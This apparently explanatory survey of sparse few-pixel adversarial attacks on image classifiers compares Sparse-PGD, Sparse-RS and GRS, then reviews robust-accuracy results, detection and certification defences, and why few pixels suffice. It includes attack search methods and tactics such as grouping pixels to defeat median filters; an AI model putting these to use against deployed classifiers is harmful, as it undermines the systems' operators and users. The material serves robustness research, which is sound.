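*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that on sTRADES, a model that Zhong and Liu trained against Sparse-PGD, each version of Sparse-PGD left at least 80% of test images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 61%. Sparse-PGD was the stronger attack on an ImageNet vision transformer, where its better version left 31% of images correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 40%.

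Attacks that follow the gradient can miss harmful changes on sTRADES because the gradient doesn't lead to them. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and they usually guard against it by including an attack that ignores the gradient.

Sparse-AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the attacks it combines breaks it, so it can't do worse than any of them. Zhong and Liu write that it beats the other attacks by a considerable margin in all cases, but on the two CIFAR-10 models they trained against Sparse-PGD, it gained at most 0.1 percentage points over Sparse-RS alone, so the gradient attacks added almost nothing there.

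Running all the attacks is also slow. A forward pass computes the scores for one image, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much computation. Each step of Sparse-PGD uses both, so it takes about as much computation as three forward passes, while each step of Sparse-RS takes one. For an image that resists every attack, the full test is equivalent to 70,000 forward passes.

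### A proposal and an acceptance rule

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats all these attacks as versions of one procedure, which repeatedly proposes a new set of pixels and colours and then applies a rule for whether to adopt it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to make its proposals and adopts every one, even if the margin has risen. Sparse-RS makes random proposals and adopts only improvements. The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to make proposals but adopts only improvements.

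The case for checking every proposal rests on a bound for a single pixel:

|Δm − ⟨g, v⟩| ≤ λC/2

Here v is the change to the pixel's colour and g is the gradient at that pixel. The predicted change in the margin, ⟨g, v⟩, is each channel's slope times its colour change, summed over the C channels. Δm is the true change in the margin. The local curvature, λ, limits how quickly the slope can change as the colour changes.

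The proof tracks the slope as the pixel changes from its old colour to its new one. After the colour has moved a distance s, the slope differs from its starting value by at most λs. Over a path of length L, these errors add up to at most λL²/2. Each channel can change by at most 1, so L² is at most C, which gives the bound.

In the greyscale example, the slope rises from −2 at black to 4 at white, so λ is 6 and the bound is 3. The margin was predicted to fall by 2 but rose by 1, an error of exactly 3.

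For a colour pixel, the error in the gradient's prediction can reach 1.5λ, so an improvement is guaranteed only if the predicted fall is larger than that. An ℓ∞ attack with a common limit of 8/255 changes each channel by at most about 3% of its range. Because the error grows with the square of the change, the bound for one pixel is about a thousand times smaller.

The paper doesn't estimate λ, and many networks have kinks where the slope jumps, so the bound shows how predictions can fail but not how often they do. To test the predictions, the researchers stopped searches partway on 17 models and compared predicted changes with true ones. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. When they added a pixel, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on the five ImageNet models.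 The size of the gradient is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of a full pixel change.

The sign of the gradient was more useful. For each channel, it indicates whether to set the value to 0 or 1. If raising red and blue would lower the margin but raising green would increase it, the program makes the pixel magenta. The colour chosen this way was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. Choosing a pixel is harder than choosing its colour, which takes only three signs, because it means ranking thousands of pixels whose predictions are all unreliable.

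On ImageNet, colours chosen by sign led to an improvement only 6% to 22% more often than random colours. They did slightly worse than random colours on sTRADES and a related model that Zhong and Liu also trained against Sparse-PGD.

Each step of GRS goes as follows:

1. Choose some current pixels to drop, strongly favouring those that seem to contribute least. The gradient ranks these fairly well on ImageNet.
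2. Choose the same number of new pixels, with only a mild preference for those that the gradient ranks highly.
3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs.
4. Compute the true margin and keep the swap only if the margin has fallen.
5. After a rejection, leave the rejected pixels out of later proposals until a swap succeeds or too few other pixels remain.

Step 2 is mild because adding pixels that are expected to lower the margin can raise it instead. On two robust ImageNet models, the top 0.1% of candidate pixels were expected to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

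GRS beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it on 17 of 18 main tests, using less than half the maximum computation. GRS's designers ran this comparison and chose three of GRS's settings on two of the ImageNet models, though with separate images. GRS needs the gradient, so it can't replace Sparse-RS when an attacker sees only the model's scores.

### What keeping only improvements is worth

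The paper illustrates the acceptance rule with a CIFAR-10-sized image of 1,024 pixels and a budget of 20. In this example, 50 of the pixels help the attacker, each of them lowers the margin by the same amount, and the label changes once the set contains 10 of them. The gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful.

A program that adopts every proposal is then choosing sets at random. A set of 20 contains 184,756 different groups of 10 pixels, and the chance that a given group consists of all helpful pixels is at most (50/1,024)¹⁰, or about 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one success in 70 million tries. The exact chance is lower, about one in 250 million, because this calculation rounds up and counts some sets more than once.

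Now let the program swap one pixel at a time and keep only improvements. If the set contains no helpful pixels yet, a swap succeeds whenever the new pixel is one of the 50 helpful ones among the 1,004 outside the set. That takes about 20 tries. Going from nine helpful pixels to ten is slower, because the program must also avoid dropping one it already has:

(11/20) × (41/1,004) ≈ 0.022, or about 45 tries.

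Adding up all ten stages gives about 300 steps.

The difference is so large because each helpful pixel lowers the margin, but the label changes only once all ten are in place.

In practice, pixels don't all contribute equally, and some help only in combination. But the researchers found that the separate effects of adding one pixel and dropping another almost add up to the effect of swapping them, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This supports part of the simplified model, though it doesn't test combinations of many pixels.

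Tests without the rule give more direct evidence. When GRS adopted every proposal, the share of images it failed to break rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. In an earlier version of the attack, replacing the sign-based colours with random ones worsened the result by only 0.9 to 2.5 points. The acceptance rule evidently matters more than the method of picking colours.

Zhong and Liu attribute gradient masking to the shape of the allowed set, because projection often pushes an update away from the direction of the gradient, while the GRS paper attributes it to the acceptance rule. On sTRADES, GRS left 58% of images correctly classified with its normal rule and 87% when it accepted every proposal, although both versions used the gradient in the same way to make proposals. That favours the acceptance rule as the explanation, but the gradient was also at fault, since the pixels it ranked highly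 on that model tended to be worse choices than those it ranked low.

### How weak attacks flatter a model

An attack may fail only because it searched poorly for pixels to change, so old reports that models are fragile are more reliable than old reports that models are robust. The least convincing evidence of robustness is that a model resists the same attack it was trained against.

Zhong and Liu report that a CIFAR-10 model trained against PGD0 kept a robust accuracy of 56.0% when PGD0 attacked it with a budget of 20 pixels, but only 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack with the same budget. The training had mostly taught the model to resist PGD0's search method.

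An attack that avoids gradients can still miss many vulnerable images if its search is weak. ABS, a classifier for handwritten digits, runs a long optimization for every prediction, so computing its gradient takes too much computation. Under an earlier black-box attack that could change up to 12 pixels, ABS got 31% of images wrong. Croce and colleagues raised this to 55% with Sparse-RS, and from 23% to 51% on a second version of the classifier. They used only 100 images, but increases of 24 and 28 percentage points are too large to attribute to chance.

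The number of steps matters too. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still fooling the classifier on new images when it reached its limit of 10,000 queries, so even the standard test misses some harmful changes. On sTRADES, robust accuracy is 61.3% under sparse-AutoAttack, but *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that only 56.3% of images withstand both sparse-AutoAttack and GRS.

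## How many changed pixels current classifiers withstand

Changing ten pixels, about 1% of the total, is enough to make a standard CIFAR-10 classifier mislabel almost every test image. Networks trained to resist attacks withstand more changed pixels, but tests that alter small blocks of pixels show that the best published figures overstate these networks' robustness.

The table below gives robust accuracy under GRS, the attack from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, or under an earlier version that was about equally strong on CIFAR-10. The networks in the second and third rows come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant models. Zhong and Liu trained the last two, sAT and sTRADES, against their own attack, Sparse-PGD.

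| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | about 94% | 6.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes | 87.4% | 45.2% | 22.5% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Trained against ℓ2 changes | 89.8% | 59.6% | 32.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 71.2% | 57.3% | 34.8% | 19.7% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | – | – | 58.0% | – |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. The clean accuracies come from Zhong and Liu, who appear to have tested the same trained networks. The exception is the figure for standard training, which comes from their own ResNet-18 with a slightly different design. Each robust accuracy is based on 1,000 or 2,000 images, so the sampling error can reach three percentage points.

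The table also shows roughly how many pixels must be changed to make a network misclassify half of the images it normally gets right. Fewer than three are enough for the standard network, since a three-pixel budget already cuts its accuracy to 21.8%. The ℓ∞ network takes just over five, the ℓ2 network seven or eight, and sAT 16 or 17.

On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ordinary photographs correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under attack, is 17.2% when the attack can change 20 of a photograph's 50,176 pixels, 3.3% at 50 pixels and 0.9% at 100. Fooling the classifier takes more changed pixels on a photograph than on a CIFAR-10 image, but they are a much smaller share of the image, since 50 pixels are 0.1% of the photograph.

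Even these figures slightly overstate robustness, because GRS and sparse-AutoAttack each miss some images that the other breaks. If an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds, the ResNet-50's robust accuracy falls to 15.0%, 2.0% and 0.3%.

### How far robustness carries over

Most attack-resistant networks are trained against faint changes to the whole image, known as ℓ∞ perturbations. This training also helps when an attacker changes five pixels, raising accuracy under attack from 6.0% for the standard network to 45.2% for the ℓ∞-trained one. At 20 pixels, little of the benefit remains.

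The size of the change suggests why. Someone who may set 20 pixels to any colour can move far outside the limits used in training:

| Limit used in training | Largest distance a 20-pixel change can reach | Ratio | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | 1 | 32 | 3.1% to 5.0% |
| ℓ2 distance of 0.5 | 7.7 | 15 | 6.4% to 11.8% |
| ℓ1 distance of 12 | 60 | 5 | about 17% |

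The first two rows each cover four convolutional networks tested with GRS. The last covers two networks that Zhong and Liu tested with sparse-AutoAttack, whose resistance lowers their accuracy on clean images to only 76% and 81%. Robust accuracy rises as the ratio falls, as one would expect if networks mainly learn to resist changes about as large as those in their training. Size is probably only part of the explanation, because attacks under an ℓ1 limit also tend to concentrate on fewer pixels, as Zhong and Liu point out, so training against them is closer to training against sparse attacks.

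### Blocks of pixels within the same budget

Zhong and Liu also attacked sTRADES with square blocks whose pixels could take any colour. The network's robust accuracy was 61.7% against 20 scattered pixels under sparse-AutoAttack, but 46.7% against two 3 by 3 blocks, which contain at most 18 pixels in total.

They interpret this as a limit of adversarial training, which often fails against types of change that were not used in training. But a pixel budget allows any arrangement, including blocks. Two 3 by 3 blocks contain at most 18 pixels, so every successful attack with them is also a successful 20-pixel attack, and the true robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 pixels can't be above 46.7% on those images. The 58.0% in the table, measured with the strongest single scattered-pixel attack, is more than 11 points too high.

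The discrepancy is much larger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. A network trained with the sAT method kept 61.2% accuracy against 200 scattered pixels but only 10.0% against two 10-by-10 blocks, also 200 pixels in total. Each figure comes from 500 images, far too many for chance to explain a 51-point gap.

The blocks may do better because their positions are easier to search. A 3 by 3 block fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 positions, which gives about 400,000 pairs of positions, compared with 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 separate pixels. A search that swaps scattered pixels a few at a time might also discard a partly formed block if the block lowers the margin only once most of its pixels are changed.

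Training a network against block attacks makes it more robust to them. A network trained on 3 by 3 blocks kept 72.3% accuracy when the attacker could change two such blocks, and one trained on 10 by 10 blocks kept 35.8% on ImageNet-100. A defender who wants a network to withstand every arrangement of 20 changed pixels would presumably have to train and test it on both blocks and scattered pixels.

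### What sparse adversarial training costs

Zhong and Liu trained sAT by running 20 steps of Sparse-PGD on each batch of images and then training the network on the attacked images. sTRADES uses the same attack with a loss that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. They trained both networks with a budget of 120 pixels, six times the 20 pixels used in the main test, because a larger training budget partly makes up for the weakness of a short attack.

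On CIFAR-10, sTRADES is about four percentage points less accurate on clean images than the standard ResNet-18, and sAT is about nine points less accurate. sTRADES is therefore better than sAT in both clean accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet-100, the sAT network scored 86.2% on clean images and the standard one 83.0%, but with 500 images this difference could be chance.

Zhong and Liu also ran a test closer to real use, with photographs from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Changing 600 pixels, about 1.2% of the image, reduced a standard network's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.3%, while an sAT network's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 85.4%.

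The original photographs ranged from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, and the researchers resized them all to 224 by 224 before the attack. When the original was small, the attacker could therefore change details finer than any the camera had recorded. The 85.4% figure also comes only from changing scattered pixels, so changing blocks of pixels might lower it considerably.

Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a 20-step attack multiplies the total by roughly 20. Using fewer steps reduces the computation, but *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* reports that training with a single step lowers the robust accuracy of sTRADES from 61.7% to 31.0%, and that of sAT from 36.2% to zero.

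The failure of the one-step sAT network is easy to overlook during training. In one run, the network correctly labelled 90.4% of images under the one-step attack and 77.5% of clean images, but sparse-AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Varying the strength of the one-step changes did not reveal the weakness either, and the stronger attack chose very different pixels. The paper concludes that a one-step attack chooses poor positions for its changes, and the network learns to resist changes only in those positions.

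Raising the training budget to 120 pixels left robust accuracy at zero and cut clean accuracy to 32.5%. To fix this, the paper proposes training with softer labels, which spread some probability over several classes, and with a loss that balances clean and attacked images. It reports that this prevents the collapse and narrows the gap to 20-step training.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

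*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured robust accuracy under GRS on 1,000 ImageNet images. One transformer, XCiT-S12, did much better than the convolutional networks. Its attention mechanism relates feature channels to one another instead of image tiles.

| ImageNet network | Training | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
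| ResNet-18 | Against ℓ∞ changes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Against ℓ∞ changes | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Against ℓ∞ changes, faster method | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | Against ℓ∞ changes | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

With 20 pixels changed, ℓ∞ training barely helped the ResNets, and the smaller ℓ∞-trained ResNet did worse than the standard ResNet-50. XCiT still classified more than twice as many images correctly as any of the ResNets.

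The comparison does not establish that the architecture explains XCiT's result. A different group trained XCiT with a recipe designed for transformers, and no ResNet in the comparison used that recipe. Clean accuracy may also differ, and a network that labels more unaltered images correctly has more correct labels that could survive an attack.

Still, the two ResNet-50s trained against ℓ∞ changes with different methods are only 3.4 points apart at 20 pixels, while XCiT leads the better one by 24 points. Differences in training could explain XCiT's whole lead only if they mattered much more for XCiT than for the ResNet-50s.

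Some of the lead may reflect weaker attacks. At 50 pixels, XCiT classified 26.4% of images correctly under GRS alone, but only 23.4% under GRS and sparse-AutoAttack together. Since combining the attacks lowered the figure by three points, a better search would probably lower it further.

XCiT's lead over convolutional networks is also much smaller on CIFAR-10. With 20 pixels changed, an XCiT trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 8.5%, compared with 3.1% to 5.0% for the convolutional networks with the same type of training. The four convolutional networks trained against ℓ2 changes kept 6.4%, 7.5%, 7.9% and 11.8%, so training mattered about as much as architecture on these small images.

 

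All of these networks choose from a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, and chat models that accept images are built and trained differently, so XCiT's results do not indicate how many changed pixels they would withstand. The main comparisons in Zhong and Liu and in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* include neither kind of model.

### Filtering out the changed pixels

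A median filter seems a natural defence against changes to isolated pixels. It replaces each colour value with the median of the values in a window around it, usually 3 by 3 pixels. If eight values in the window are 0.5 and the attacker has set the ninth to 1, the median is still 0.5 and the change disappears.

The attacker can respond to a 3 by 3 median filter by grouping the changed pixels, because five changed values out of nine are enough to control the median. A white 3 by 3 block on a black background survives the filter as a plus sign of five pixels, so two such blocks would leave ten changed pixels in the filtered image.

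The filter also removes real detail, which matters most in small images, where an eye or a wheel may be only a few pixels wide. A fair test has to measure this loss and let the attacker target the filter and classifier together. Random search makes this joint attack easy because it needs only the final scores. Attacking the classifier alone and filtering the images afterwards tests the defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

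### Detecting attacked images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that examines batches of images instead of single ones. It compares incoming images with a set of clean ones, using the features that the classifier computes just before its final scores. It measures how widely these features spread across the batch and how much each image's features vary when the program adds slight random noise.

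The program repeatedly shuffles the clean and incoming images together and measures the differences that arise by chance. It uses these differences to set the threshold so that about 5% of clean batches trigger the alarm.

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught essentially every batch of 50 images attacked with Sparse-PGD, at budgets from 10 to 100 pixels, but that attack was not designed to avoid detection. Zhou and colleagues also describe an adaptive attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector at once. The detector caught 81.8% of batches of ten and 100% of batches of 30 or more under this attack. However, the adaptive attack works under an ℓ∞ limit, which restricts how much each pixel can change rather than how many pixels can change. The results therefore don't show what an adaptive attacker could do by changing a few pixels to any colour.

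The detector also needs many attacked images in the same batch. In a test with ℓ∞ attacks, it flagged 65% of batches in which five of the 50 images were attacked, but only 5% of those with one attacked image, no better than its false-alarm rate. Larger batches helped only a little at that concentration, with the detector flagging 11% of batches that had 20 attacked images among 1,000.

A single altered image submitted among ordinary traffic would therefore probably go undetected. An alarm also applies to the whole batch, so the operator still has to find the altered images in it. The method is better suited to detecting a sustained attack, such as a stream of altered images uploaded from one account.

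### Proofs by majority vote

A certificate holds even if someone later finds a better attack. To obtain one, randomized ablation keeps a small random set of pixels, blanks out the rest and classifies what remains with a specially trained model. It repeats this with many random sets and returns the most common label.

The proof depends on how often a draw includes a changed pixel. Suppose each draw keeps 75 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and the attacker has changed five. The chance that a draw misses all five is

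(949/1,024) × (948/1,023) × (947/1,022) × (946/1,021) × (945/1,020) ≈ 0.683.

The attacker can therefore influence at most 31.7% of the votes, whatever colours he chooses. If "cat" had 85% of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least 53.3% and still wins. If it had 80%, it could fall to 48.3%, so the certificate fails. The defender estimates the original share from a finite number of draws, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

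The same calculation limits how many changed pixels the method can certify against. With 75 visible pixels, nine changed ones can affect 49.7% of the votes and ten can affect 53.4%, so even a unanimous vote can't certify more than nine. To certify 20, each draw may keep at most 34 pixels, or 3.3% of the image. The classifier would then have to recognise an object from 34 scattered pixels, so certifying against more changed pixels usually lowers clean accuracy.

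### Proofs about the network itself

Verifiers instead analyse the network's arithmetic. Many calculate lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the final margin is above zero, no allowed change can alter the label.

Calculations that prove a network is robust work best when the allowed images form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two allowed images is also allowed. Images allowed under a limit on the number of changed pixels don't form a convex set. A verifier can use a larger convex set instead, but if that set includes too many extra images, the proof fails even for a robust network.

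Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, identify the convex hull of the images within the pixel budget, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. They measure each pixel's change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. For example, a greyscale pixel that darkens from 0.8 to 0.6 has a share of a quarter, because it could have fallen by 0.8. An image belongs to the hull if all its values are valid and these shares add up to at most the pixel budget. For a colour pixel, only the channel with the largest share counts.

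To see what the exact hull adds, suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 8 and the attacker may change two pixels. One pixel can lower the margin by 5, another by 2, and 20 others by 1 each.

- If the verifier allows every pixel to change, the margin could fall by 27, to −19.
- If it keeps only the limit on the sum of the shares and ignores the valid range, it must assume that the strongest pixel can change by twice its range. The margin could then fall by 10, to −2.
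- Over the convex hull, the largest fall is 5 + 2 = 7. The margin stays at 1, which proves that the label can't change.

A linear function has the same minimum over the hull as over the set of two-pixel attacks. Using the hull removes only the error from describing the allowed images imprecisely. A deep network isn't linear, so the verifier still has to enclose the network's calculations between linear bounds, which can be too loose.

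Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added this calculation to CoVerD, an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks. CoVerD then ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as before on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The networks were fully connected and convolutional classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale clothing images) and CIFAR-10.

Making a verifier three times faster doesn't necessarily let it handle more changed pixels. A 784-pixel MNIST digit has 156 times as many sets of five pixels as sets of four. Verifiers can rule out many sets at once, so their running time need not grow by the same factor, but each extra pixel still makes the problem much harder.

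Attacks give only upper bounds on the robust accuracy of the networks in the first table. For sTRADES at 20 pixels, that bound is 46.7%. A randomized-ablation certificate wouldn't provide a lower bound for sTRADES, because it would apply to the voting classifier instead. An exact verifier could provide one, but for each image it certifies, it would have to rule out misclassification under every colouring of every set of 20 pixels.

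## Why changing a few pixels can be enough

Within a few layers, a single pixel can affect every number the network computes. This is how a tiny change can influence the label, but it doesn't explain why the label flips, since many harmless changes spread just as far. A full explanation must also account for why changing only a few pixels of an ordinary image so often produces a wrong label.

### How one pixel reaches the whole network

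In a convolution layer, each unit takes its input from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 by 3 positions. It multiplies each value in the window by a weight and adds up the products. The layer slides the same weights across the whole image, which produces a grid of sums called a feature map. It repeats this with many sets of weights.

A unit's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. With 3 by 3 windows, a unit in the first layer has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. A unit in the second layer combines nine such units, so its receptive field is 5 by 5.

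The table follows a pixel in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image through the VGG16 network that Su and colleagues attacked. The network applies max pooling between groups of convolution layers, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block and so halves the grid's width.

| Stage | Grid | Positions the pixel can affect | Share of grid | Units it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 × 32 | 3 × 3 | 0.9% | 576 |
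| Second convolution | 32 × 32 | 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 1,600 |
| First pooling | 16 × 16 | 3 × 3 | 3.5% | 576 |
| Fourth convolution | 16 × 16 | 7 × 7 | 19% | 6,272 |
| Second pooling | 8 × 8 | 4 × 4 | 25% | 2,048 |
| Sixth convolution | 8 × 8 | 8 × 8 | 100% | 16,384 |

The last column is the number of positions multiplied by the number of feature maps, which rises from 64 to 256. A pixel in the corner needs slightly more layers, but it too can affect the whole grid by the eighth of the network's 13 convolution layers.

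These numbers are upper limits because some changes don't reach later layers. If a changed value isn't the largest in its block before or after the change, max pooling discards it. ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero after each convolution, also removes any change that only makes a negative sum more negative.

A change can also grow from one layer to the next. If every weight is 0.5 and a pixel rises by 0.1, each of the nine first-layer units that include the pixel rises by 0.05. The second-layer unit directly above the pixel then rises by 9 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225, more than twice the original change. Real weights have mixed signs, so some of these contributions cancel.

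### What propagation maps show

Vargas and Su measured how far a change spreads through a ResNet. They ran the original and altered images through the network and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other, layer by layer. At each position, they took either the largest or the average difference across all feature maps. They call the result a propagation map.

In one successful attack, the change began as a small spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid. The same pattern reportedly appeared in every successful attack examined.

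However, failed attacks often looked the same as successful ones. Vargas and Su moved the changed pixel to places where it no longer altered the label. In a picture of a cat, the change faded almost completely by the last layer. In a picture of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack and cut the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. In a picture of an airplane, it spread about as strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

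They also averaged the maps of 318 successful and 682 failed attacks. The successful changes tended to lie nearer the centre of the image, but the average size of the differences in each layer did not distinguish the two groups. This comparison may be less sensitive than it looks, because the printed formula subtracts the maps without taking absolute values. If the program did the same, increases and decreases would partly cancel in the average.

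The direction of a change matters as well as its size, so a change can spread widely without altering the label. Suppose the margin is 2a − b, where a and b are the activations of two units in the last layer. If a rises by 1 and b rises by 2, the margin stays the same. If a falls by 0.5 and b rises by 0.5, the margin drops by 1.5, even though both activations changed less.

### Are neighbouring pixels vulnerable too?

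Vargas and Su then tested how much the exact position matters by applying the colour change from each successful attack to one of the eight adjacent pixels. The label still changed in 33.1% of cases on LeNet and 31.3% on ResNet, compared with 3% to 5% for randomly chosen pixels.

They conclude that neighbouring pixels are "equally vulnerable" and that the weakness lies in receptive fields, not in single pixels or neurons. They argue that adjacent pixels share many of the same receptive fields, so changing either one affects many of the same units.

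The results show that harmful pixels cluster, but moving the change by one pixel made about two thirds of the attacks fail, so neighbouring pixels are far from equally vulnerable. A convolution gives each position in its window its own weight, so shifting the change by one pixel can turn a large positive effect into a negative one.

Position in the image may also explain part of the gap between adjacent and random pixels. Successfully attacked pixels and their neighbours lie closer to the centre, where the object usually is, while a random pixel often lands on the background. Comparing adjacent pixels with more distant ones that are equally close to the centre would separate the effect of adjacency from that of position.

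Vargas and Su also argue that two very different networks gave similar rates because the receptive field is the weak point in both. The difference of 1.8 percentage points could be due to chance, but agreement between two networks is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Why another label can be so close

The spread of a change through the network leaves open why the harmful directions are within reach of so few pixels. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, offer a geometric answer. (Hamming distance is another name for ℓ0 distance, and they count single input values, so a colour pixel counts as three.)

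They start with a simplified classifier that applies m tests to an image. Each test multiplies the n input values by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and checks whether the total is positive or negative. Geometrically, each test is a hyperplane, a flat boundary that cuts the space of images in two. Together the tests cut the space into cells, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs, and the classifier assigns a label to each cell.

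The weights form a table with m rows and n columns, in which column j shows how the value of each test changes when input j rises. Shamir and colleagues prove that if some combination of at most k columns has the sign pattern of a chosen cell, an attacker can move any starting image into that cell by changing at most k inputs.

The proof takes one step. Write the test results for image x as Mx + b, where M is the table of weights and b holds the constants. Let d be a change to k inputs for which Md has the desired signs. After adding c times this change, the results are

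Mx + b + c × Md.

As c grows, the last term outweighs the others, and every test ends up with the desired sign.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs and two tests:

A = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2

B = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1

At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, A is −0.5 and B is 0.5. The attacker wants the opposite signs, A positive and B negative.

Changing one input can't do this, because raising either input raises both test values and lowering it lowers both. But the first column minus the second is (2 − 1, 1 − 2) = (1, −1), which has the right signs. Raising x₁ by 0.6 and lowering x₂ by 0.6 gives A = 0.1 and B = −0.1, so changing two inputs is enough.

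However, the new values, 1.1 and −0.1, are outside the valid range. The theorem doesn't limit how far an input may move, which is its main weakness as an explanation of attacks on images.

More inputs can solve the problem. Suppose we add x₃ with the same weights as x₁, and x₄ with the same weights as x₂, and adjust the constants so that A and B again start at −0.5 and 0.5 when every input is 0.5. The attacker can now raise x₁ and x₃ by 0.3 each and lower x₂ and x₄ by 0.3 each. A and B come out at 0.1 and −0.1 as before, and all four inputs stay in range, but the attack is less sparse because it changes four inputs instead of two.

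### Twenty tests and a million cells

Shamir and colleagues determine how many inputs an image needs before changing one or two of them is usually enough to alter the classification, assuming random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative.

For one change, a given column has the desired pattern with probability 1 in 2^m. They therefore expect a single change to be enough once n exceeds 2^m. With 20 tests, that is 1,048,576 inputs, about seven times as many as an ImageNet photograph has. The threshold is approximate, since at exactly that size the chance that at least one column has the pattern is about 63%, or 86% counting the option of lowering an input, which reverses all the signs.

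Two changes are far more powerful. By varying the amounts and directions of the two changes, the attacker can produce exactly 2m different sign patterns from any two columns. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of columns, so the total number of patterns, including repeats, is about mn². Setting this equal to 2^m gives

n ≈ √(2^m / m).

For 20 tests, the result is √(1,048,576 / 20) ≈ 229, which Shamir and colleagues round to 250. Adding a second change cuts the required number of inputs from about a million to a few hundred.

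They could not prove this estimate, because pairs that share a column also share some patterns. In a test with 250 inputs, all pairs together produced about 35% of the possible patterns, half of the 70% expected without this overlap. They call the estimate an excellent approximation, which overstates its accuracy at that size, but the coverage rises quickly as the number of inputs grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, which give about 180 times as many pair patterns as there are cells, again counting repeats.

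One colour pixel has three inputs. For three columns and 20 tests, Shamir and colleagues' formula for larger groups gives 2 × (1 + 19 + 171) = 382 patterns. An attacker who can change any one of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image could therefore reach at most 391,168 of the 2^20 (about a million) cells, or 37%. Even in this simple model, one-pixel attacks should sometimes work and often fail.

Real weights aren't random. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and often similar effects, so many of the pairs probably duplicate each other, and a real image offers fewer distinct options than its number of inputs suggests.

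### From flat boundaries to deep networks

Shamir and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks, where m is now the number of labels. A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear, meaning it is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the image space.

Their algorithm starts with an image x and any image y that has the desired label. It moves in a straight line from x to y and records the path that the network's m scores follow. Then it returns to x, picks m inputs and tries to make the scores follow the same path by adjusting only those.

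Within one linear region, this means solving m equations with m unknowns. For example, suppose the cat score rises by 2 per unit of the first free input and by 1 per unit of the second, while the dog score rises by 1 and 2, respectively. To raise the cat score by 0.1 and lower the dog score by 0.1, the algorithm raises the first input by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. When it reaches the edge of the region, it recalculates the equations and continues.

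The algorithm adjusts the same inputs at every step, so it never changes more than m inputs, however many steps it takes. If it reaches the end of the path, the altered image has exactly the same scores as y. This reasoning works only for ℓ0 distance, because under ℓ2 the small steps could add up to a large change.

The algorithm can get stuck. After it crosses into a new region, the equations may send it straight back into the old one. Letting one more input vary gives it a way to avoid this, which is why the prediction is m + 1. The steps could also shrink until the algorithm stops making progress, and Shamir and colleagues have no proof that this can't happen.

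They tried the method on MNIST, using a small network with one hidden layer and 95.7% accuracy. They allowed changes to the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images. By changing those 11 pixels in different ways, they turned a 7 into each of the nine other digits, and the scores they report for one case match the target to two decimal places. They found no solution with ten pixels. The demonstration fits the prediction well, but it covers one digit and a very simple network, and the method does not keep pixel values within the valid range.

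### What the valid range changes

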